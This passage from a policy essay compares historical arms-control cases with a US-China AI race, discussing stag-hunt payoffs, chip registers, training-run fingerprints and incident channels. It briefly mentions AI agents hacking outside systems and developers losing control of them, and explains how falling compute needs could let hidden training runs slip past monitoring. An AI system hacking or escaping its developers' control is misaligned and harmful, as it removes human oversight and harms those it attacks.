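The strategy that Collins saw in Gorbachev's conduct came from the American psychologist Charles Osgood. In a talk at Harvard, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), Osgood said that every move in the Cold War produced "a corresponding military reaction and a psychological mirror image". He thought this was reason for hope, because governments that responded so readily to threats might also respond to reassurance. He proposed that one side make a small concession without waiting for a treaty, invite the other to respond, and make a larger concession if it did. He called this graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

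Each step should be small enough that the country would remain safe if its rival ignored it. This makes the first move much easier to justify in a stag hunt. In the earlier example, a state that moved first needed at least a 50 per cent chance that its rival would reciprocate. Suppose it instead starts with a small step that lowers its payoff by only 0.2 if the rival ignores it, because it can still race afterwards. Its payoff is then 4 if the rival reciprocates and 1.8 if not, compared with 2 if it races straight away, so it needs only about a 9 per cent chance that the rival will reciprocate.

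This calculation assumes that a rival who matches the small step will match the large ones. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, quoted by Sarah Bidgood, objects that nothing in GRIT ensures this, and that the temptation to cheat grows with the stakes. A rival planning to cheat later could match the first few steps without giving up much.

People often cite 1963 as the first trial. In June, Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere if other countries did too. According to Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days later. The two countries agreed on a hotline within ten days and then on a treaty banning tests above ground. The exchange stalled that autumn, when America's allies grew nervous and an election approached.

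Kennedy was probably not following Osgood. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* describes him as familiar with Osgood's book, and Bidgood found a copy, sent by a man in Michigan, listed among Kennedy's papers. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he hadn't heard of GRIT until many years later, and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. The episode still shows that a rival may respond quickly to an unexpected concession, at least when a recent crisis has frightened both sides.

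The other main example is the autumn of 1991. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev promised similar cuts on 5 October, as Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* records. The exchange fits some of Osgood's six rules better than others:

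| Osgood's rule | Autumn 1991 |
|---|---|
| Take larger risks only as the rival responds | No: Bush gave up whole classes of weapon in one speech |
| Vary the kind and place of the steps | Partly: the cuts covered land and sea, but all were nuclear |
| Don't let the rival predict the steps | Yes |
| Sincerely aim to reduce tension | Partly: keeping warheads secure was a large part of the aim |
| Announce each step in advance and invite a response | Yes |
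| Continue for a long time whatever the rival does | Untested: Gorbachev answered within eight days |

The events of 1991 are also weaker evidence for GRIT because both governments wanted the Soviet warheads locked away, whatever they thought of each other. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August, and the Soviet Union was falling apart. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* called the scattered Soviet nuclear shells "a potential disaster waiting to happen". Sokov and Potter find in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow shared this worry, especially about weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus.

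In making the cuts, Bush also took up proposals Gorbachev had made years before (National Security Archive, 2016). Corin points out in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the promises were not legally binding and that neither side could verify them. Governments that still feared each other as much as they had in 1983 would hardly have accepted such promises.

Gorbachev's conduct from 1985 to 1988 is a better test. He made a series of concessions and kept going when Washington didn't respond, though he often conceded more than Osgood's first rule would allow. The strategy helped end the military confrontation, but Collins thinks it also caused resentment. Many Russians came to feel that the West had taken their concessions for granted, and extreme politicians used this feeling in the 1990s to push moderates into delaying the next arms treaty.

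### Argentina and Brazil open their laboratories

In the 1970s and 1980s, Argentina and Brazil were both developing technology that could produce material for nuclear bombs, and neither would join the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They wanted prestige and independence from foreign suppliers, and each worried about what the other was doing. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* describes three crises between them: a dispute over the Itaipu dam, Argentina's announcement that it could enrich uranium, and the discovery of deep shafts at Cachimbo, a Brazilian military site, that could have been used for a nuclear test.

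The rivalry between Argentina and Brazil began to ease under military rule, before democracy returned to Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. The two countries settled the dam dispute in 1979, and their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement the next year, according to Physics Today's *ABACC to the future*. Dunlap (2021), in *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980*, finds that nuclear officials made real progress towards technical cooperation even while relations were bad. Even after democracy returned, both elected governments kept open the option of "peaceful" nuclear explosives and had facilities that no international inspector could visit, according to Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*.

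The elected presidents of Argentina and Brazil, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, signed a joint declaration on peaceful nuclear use in 1985. Alfonsín took the first step towards openness in 1987, when he showed Sarney the enrichment plant that Argentina had built in secret. Sarney invited him to a Brazilian one the next year. In 1991 the two countries created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear facilities. ABACC still operates, and neither country has built a nuclear bomb.

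This was the clearest success of the five, but also the easiest case. Neither country had nuclear weapons to give up or expected the other to dominate it permanently, and both were deep in debt. Others may learn more from the sequence than from the outcome. The governments settled a practical dispute and let their scientists talk to each other years before they allowed inspections.

### The germ-weapons treaty that Moscow broke

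On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The American programme had finally succeeded after 25 years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. Giving up biological weapons was fairly safe for a country with thousands of nuclear weapons.

Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, and the Soviet Union objected at first but agreed to negotiate in 1971. The British draft would have banned research and allowed on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

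At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Some could have begun producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. An older estimate in FAS's *Biological Weapons* is that the programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people.

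One explanation is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating. For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, a double agent working for the United States fed Moscow false messages about a secret American germ-weapons programme. The White House and CIA didn't know about the operation. If Soviet leaders expanded their programme because of those messages, American disinformation helped create the threat that Nixon wanted to end.

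Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the messages did not affect the decision. The messages do not appear in the Soviet documents he obtained either, but these are weaker evidence because they date from 1986 to 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon, but he joined the programme only in 1975. Disbelief may therefore have helped keep the programme going without causing its expansion. The Soviet Union had started working on germ weapons in 1928, when no other country had such a programme, and a small group of scientists, officers and arms-industry officials had their own reasons to continue.

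The treaty offered no way to check whether countries were complying. An anthrax leak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after the director of a major laboratory defected in 1989. British and American officials then pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close it, without success. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the programme while he was denying it.

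This complicates the story of Gorbachev's changed beliefs, because he let American inspectors into missile bases but lied to them about germ weapons, perhaps because he was losing control of his military. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and promised to end it, but he left the officers who had run it in their posts. Talks on inspecting the military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, according to Leitenberg.

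### What recurs, and what AI lacks

| Case | Cost | New leaders | Means of inspection | Political dispute | Did the calm last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany | Decisive for Germany | Little effect | No agreement, but visible shipyards | Unsettled | Two years, until war |
| Washington Treaty | Heavy for all three main powers | New American president in 1921 | Shared data and visible shipyards | Settled for about a decade | Until the end of 1936 |
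| United States and Soviet Union | Heavy, above all for Moscow | Gorbachev | Satellites, then inspectors; none for the 1991 pledges | Mostly settled by 1991 | For decades, but most treaties have ended |
| Argentina and Brazil | Both deep in debt | Elected presidents | Each inspects the other | Settled in 1979 | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Minor | Little effect in Moscow | None | Unsettled | The United States stopped, the Soviet Union expanded |

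Five chosen cases can't show which condition matters most, but they show that inspection matters more for some weapons than for others. The battleship treaty could work without inspectors because battleships were hard to hide. The germ-weapons treaty needed them because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons.

AI falls somewhere between the two. A trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, and outsiders can't tell how capable it is or whether an army is using it. In these respects it resembles a germ. But the chips and data centres needed to train the best models are hard to hide, and they are AI's closest equivalent to a countable weapon.

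Counting chips would have the same weakness as counting missile launchers in 1972. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip, just as the superpowers put more warheads on each missile, so a fixed number of chips would allow more powerful AI every year. The Stimson Center also points out that AI progress is continuous and has no milestone like a Moon landing, so it would be hard to agree on where to stop.

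Cost limits AI development less than it limited battleship building, because AI has paying customers. A long fall in demand or share prices could change that, but it would affect the companies before the governments.

Either country could get a new leader, though the timing is easier to predict in Washington than in Beijing because Xi Jinping has no term limit. Their main political dispute, over Taiwan, is not close to a settlement. By contrast, Argentina and Brazil settled their dispute over a dam before they opened their nuclear laboratories to each other, and the naval powers signed agreements on China and the Pacific alongside their limits on battleships.

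AI also differs in what people expect to happen to the country that comes second. Katō could accept three tons for every five because a smaller fleet could still defend Japan, and a nuclear power can stop building once it has enough missiles to retaliate. If a government believes that even a small lead in AI would let its rival dominate it, it won't feel safe accepting anything less than equality, however good the inspections are.

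## What could stop race beliefs about AI from reinforcing themselves?

Good inspections could change what two wary governments believe about each other and persuade them to hold back, unless each believes that coming second would mean subjugation. Other remedies would make winning look less valuable, make the danger look greater, or stop companies from fearing a less careful competitor. American and Chinese leaders began discussing a few such remedies in 2026, but by the end of November they hadn't announced anything that either side could check.

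### Checking that the rival holds back

A government can look for the chips and data centres that its rival would need to race, even though it can't inspect the rival's intentions. If the two countries banned training runs above a certain size, inspectors would first need a register of advanced chips. This is feasible because only a few factories make them, so each chip could be registered as it leaves. A chip could later show roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server in a known place. If the server gets the answer within a thousandth of a second of sending the message, the chip is at most about 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

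Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it is working on, a short code computed from the model's internal numbers without revealing them. The developer would later give inspectors a record of its training runs, and they would repeat small parts of the training to check that the fingerprints match. A secret run would leave fingerprints that the developer couldn't explain.

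Inspectors could examine a random sample of the registered chips instead of every one. If a banned run uses a share *f* of the chips, a sample of *n* will include at least one chip used in the run with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A sample of 60 gives about a 95 per cent chance of catching a run on 5 per cent of the chips, whether the country has ten thousand chips or ten million. For a run on 1 per cent, the same chance requires a sample of about 300.

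The main weakness is that some chips would never get onto the register. China is building its own chip industry, and outsiders can't easily count the chips made in factories they can't enter. Beijing would also have to trust monitoring devices in American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in the H20 chip, after American politicians had proposed tracking the location of exported ones.

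But inspections don't have to be perfect. Suppose a government thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as to comply, and that an honest country passes inspection 95 per cent of the time. If inspectors miss a share *m* of cheating, then after a clean inspection the odds that the rival is complying are 0.95 to *m*. How large *m* can be depends on how much trust the government needs, and in the stag hunt that depends on what happens to a state that holds back alone:

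| Value of holding back alone | Trust needed | Share of cheating that inspectors must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 53% |
| −4 | 86% | 84% |
| −100 | 99% | 99% |

Inspectors who miss nearly half of all cheating are good enough for a government that sees second place as a serious setback, but even very good inspectors are not enough for one that sees it as permanent subjugation.

Inspections also reduce the harm from cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat early four times out of five, and an early warning lets the other state join the race and still get 1.8 points. A state that holds back while the other races then gets 1.44 points on average, up from 0. To choose to hold back, it now needs to be only 36 per cent sure that the other will do the same, down from 67 per cent.

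Shared testing would be a more modest way to build confidence. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Abiri, the critic of the "Regulation Sacrifice", argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If both countries required similar tests, each could see the other's companies spending time on them. A developer could still use an untested model internally, and addressing this would require evaluators inside the companies. A good test of hacking ability might also teach the rival something about hacking, but the governments could avoid much of this problem by exchanging methods and keeping the test questions secret.

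### A line to call after an accident

Inspections would take years to negotiate, but an incident channel is fairly easy to set up. The United States and China agreed to create one at the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks one government could use the channel to assure the other that it hadn't ordered an attack in cases like the OpenAI hacks, which reached an Australian government data portal.

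A phone call alone wouldn't be very reassuring, because a government that had ordered an attack would also say it was an accident. The caller would need to offer evidence, such as the agent's logs, or visibly shut the agent down. It isn't clear that the planned channel will work like this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments haven't said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

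China might also stop answering in a crisis. It suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Officials who speak every month about minor incidents would at least know whom to call about a major one. Defence officials from the two countries held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication on 2–3 November.

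A channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents could prevent an accident from convincing one that the other will do anything to win, but it can't show that either is holding back.

### Making second place less frightening

Another approach is to promise the loser a share of the winnings. In the earlier example based on the RAND model, first place was worth 10 and second place 2, and the 2 points a country gained by accelerating outweighed the shared cost of 1. Suppose the winner must give the loser 3 points. First place is then worth 7 and second place 5, and accelerating gains a country only 0.5. The game becomes a stag hunt in which each country should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to hold back.

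*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that companies commit in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to make up a substantial share of the world economy. Governments could make a similar bargain over access to advanced models for medicine, science and industry, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons.

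But a country with a decisive advantage could break its promise, and nobody could punish it. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. Trump has also made the promise hard to believe. In September he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

The leader could share benefits as they arrive instead of promising them for later. It could give a rival a copy of a model to keep, but Washington would hesitate to do this because the rival could also use the copy for military purposes. Offers of access, such as renting out a model, may not be worth much if the leader can withdraw that access overnight. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they are now allowed to buy, because China was trying to build its own.

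Benefit sharing therefore seems to ease the fear of being left poor much more than the fear of being conquered. A nuclear-armed state can do more about the second fear by strengthening its own deterrent, which doesn't depend on a future winner's generosity.

### Making the danger look shared

Evidence of danger can help even in a prisoner's dilemma, where each government would race even if it trusted the other to hold back. If both governments come to expect more harm from a race, the dilemma can become a stag hunt, in which each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Developers could provide such evidence by publishing accounts of their accidents, and scientists from both countries could study how to keep AI under control.

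Some Chinese officials and scientists are already worried about AI. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, wrote in a paper shared with CBS News that the hidden danger of human extinction was "growing by the day". *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security has argued that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule. Rival governments can fear an uncontrollable AI for very different reasons and still both want to avoid building one.

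However, frightening news can make winning the race look more valuable. An official who reads that AI agents broke into a technology company might decide that his own country needs agents like that. Much depends on what the developer publishes. An account of how its staff lost control of the agents gives other governments a reason for caution, while a list of everything the agents hacked might make them want similar agents as weapons.

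Each government also distrusts warnings from the other country. When he dismissed American warnings about AI, Trump said that "the only one that is happy about it is China", while Beijing suspected that Americans who wanted a slower pace were seeking dominance. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests a way around this that he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would keep developing AI but also reduce its risks for its own security, whatever the other did. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI likewise thinks a coordinated slowdown may be the wrong way to approach Beijing. She would begin with easier tasks, such as sharing cybersecurity practices, keeping AI away from terrorists and holding low-level talks on technical details.

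Sheehan's proposal is probably the easiest of these remedies to start, since it requires no agreement or trust. But two countries could take safety more seriously and still feel they had to hurry. Even so, a government that had studied the danger for itself would have a better reason to want an agreement later.

### Rules that bind every company

A developer that wants to be careful has to worry about whether all its competitors will hold back too. In the earlier example with five rivals, each 90 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all of them would was only 59 per cent, too low for a careful developer to join them. If a law with serious penalties raised each company's probability to 99 per cent, the chance would rise to 95 per cent, without the companies having to like or trust each other more.

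Such a law might require every frontier developer to give independent evaluators access and pass their tests before releasing a model. Some politicians want much stricter limits. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

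The usual objection is that American law doesn't bind Chinese companies. Hyams, who sits on the board of a political fund that supports AI safeguards, replies that Chinese companies own only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and improve largely by learning from American models. He argues that if America slows down, they probably will too.

This is half right. Companies that copy the leader can't go much faster than the leader for long, so an American slowdown would probably slow the whole field. But the followers could keep improving until they caught up, which matters to people who want to win the race. How long the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead depends on how far ahead it is. Trump says it leads by at least a year and perhaps two, while Graylin estimates two or three months. If Trump is right, the United States could adopt much stricter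 rules than he is willing to accept and still stay ahead.

Hyams also points out that China has regulated AI tightly since 2021, with rules on deepfakes and protecting children. Those rules show that Beijing is willing to restrain its companies, but limiting how powerful a model may become would be a much greater sacrifice.

### What the proposals and talks of 2026 achieved

In July 2026, employees signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reports that Altman agreed with the aim and promised that OpenAI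 would match the commitment.

This is how trust might begin to grow in a stag hunt. One company took a step that was safe to take alone, and its main competitor promised to follow. But admitting evaluators is the least demanding of the three steps, and it doesn't slow anybody down by itself. It is useful mainly because outsiders could later confirm whether a company was keeping a more demanding promise. The companies also paused some of their work that autumn, but not on a joint schedule.

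The government offered less. Trump believed a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI, according to a *New York Times* headline that Rendall and colleagues cite. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't protect a careful company from less careful competitors. An auditor might expose a company that broke its commitments, but that would help the others only if the findings became public quickly.

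The talks with China were more surprising, given how both governments had responded to Amodei. The two governments had held a first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade consultations before Trump and Xi met in September (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng led it. Trump and Xi then agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the incident channel. The White House called it a dialogue on "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed on the term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

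When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the clearest result concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA notes that no written statement contained the agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In its account, China said that AI should stay under human control but named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Keeping humans in charge of weapons could make a crisis less dangerous, but it wouldn't slow a race to superintelligence.

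Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI, but that they hadn't gone into definitions (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*).

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government seems to have published a result by the end of the month.

Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks helps because senior officials already meet there regularly, but it also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. China's Commerce Ministry had already threatened to retaliate against the November chip rule, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium and other minerals to the United States was due to expire that month, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* explains. If the trade truce collapsed, the AI talks might end too.

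Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead made him more willing to talk. Trump's remarks suggest the same confidence makes him unwilling to share or slow down. The talks so far give neither government much reason to change its mind about the other's intentions, but two months isn't long, and Argentina and Brazil cooperated for years before they allowed nuclear inspections.

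A notable change came from inside the industry on 22 November, when Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Wang had helped write the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, so someone can hold the prize belief and still take the shared danger seriously. Such a person could support an agreement or racing even harder, depending on whether they think the rival would keep its word.

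### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei wants both a slower pace and the largest possible lead for democracies, and these aims are consistent under his assumptions. He thinks Chinese developers would take risks that American ones avoid, and that China could use a lead to dominate democracies militarily. On that view, giving up the lead would leave the most dangerous work to less careful developers.

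The combination looks like containment to Beijing, as its reaction in September showed. Amodei's plan would use up some of the American lead, and China might welcome that, but the chip restrictions would rebuild the lead.

In the stag hunt, joint restraint was worth 4 to each side, more than any other outcome. Suppose instead that joint restraint would make the American lead permanent, and is therefore worth only 2.5 to China. Racing is then better for China whether the United States holds back (3 against 2.5) or races (2 against 0), so China would reject a slowdown on those terms even if it fully trusted the United States to hold back.

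Beijing's reading can be reasonable even if it is unfair to Amodei. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, also thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Chinese officials are therefore negotiating about shared risks with someone who openly wants them to stay behind. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window", which would strengthen the motive for sabotage or a preventive attack.

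Washington could make the offer more attractive by easing some chip controls as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to agreed limits. China would gain something from restraint, and the United States could stop easing them if it found cheating. Many American officials would object that chips already delivered can't be taken back. A less risky offer would be rules that apply equally to both countries, such as compulsory tests before AI models are released. Such rules wouldn't freeze either country's position in the race, but they also wouldn't slow either one down very much.

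### The case against relying on changed beliefs

Restraint that depends on trust gives a dishonest rival a chance to get ahead. The Soviet Union expanded its germ-weapons programme while signing a treaty against such weapons, and a government that secretly wanted superintelligence would have good reason to praise restraint in public. Hawks can add that if the people urging trust were wrong, they couldn't reverse the result.

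Better algorithms could also defeat monitoring. Suppose the computing power needed to train a dangerous model halves every year. If it takes 100,000 chips today, it will take about 3,100 in five years, which a country could hide much more easily. Inspectors could keep lowering the permitted size of a training run, but eventually the limit would cover many ordinary businesses and universities. Limits on chips should slow this progress somewhat, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Even so, chip monitoring would probably provide safety for only some years, and the two countries would have to use that time to find something more lasting.

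The friendliness may not last either. Many Chinese foreign-policy specialists expect rivalry to return when Trump leaves office, if not before, according to a summary in Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*. An understanding that depends on two leaders' personal warmth gives each country little reason to expect restraint from the other after 2029.

The most basic objection is that the race might be real. In that case, telling officials that they are imagining it could do as much harm as inventing one. In the original stag hunt, the two mistakes are equally harmful if the rival can see and answer the first move. A state that trusts a committed racer gets 0 instead of 2, and a state that races against a rival who would have held back gets 2 instead of 4. If being dominated is worth −4 instead of 0, misplaced trust loses the state 6 points, and it should hold back only if it is at least 75 per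 cent sure that its rival will respond in kind.

These are good reasons not to restrain AI development based only on a rival's assurances. They are much weaker reasons to race, because they apply to trust without evidence, and inspections can provide evidence. A government that doesn't know whether its rival is racing can start with measures that help in either case, such as protecting its models from theft and keeping its nuclear deterrent secure. It can also watch for signs of racing that would be hard to hide. If Beijing took central control of the country's computing power or began buying every advanced chip it could get, Washington would have much stronger evidence than another speech about winning could provide.
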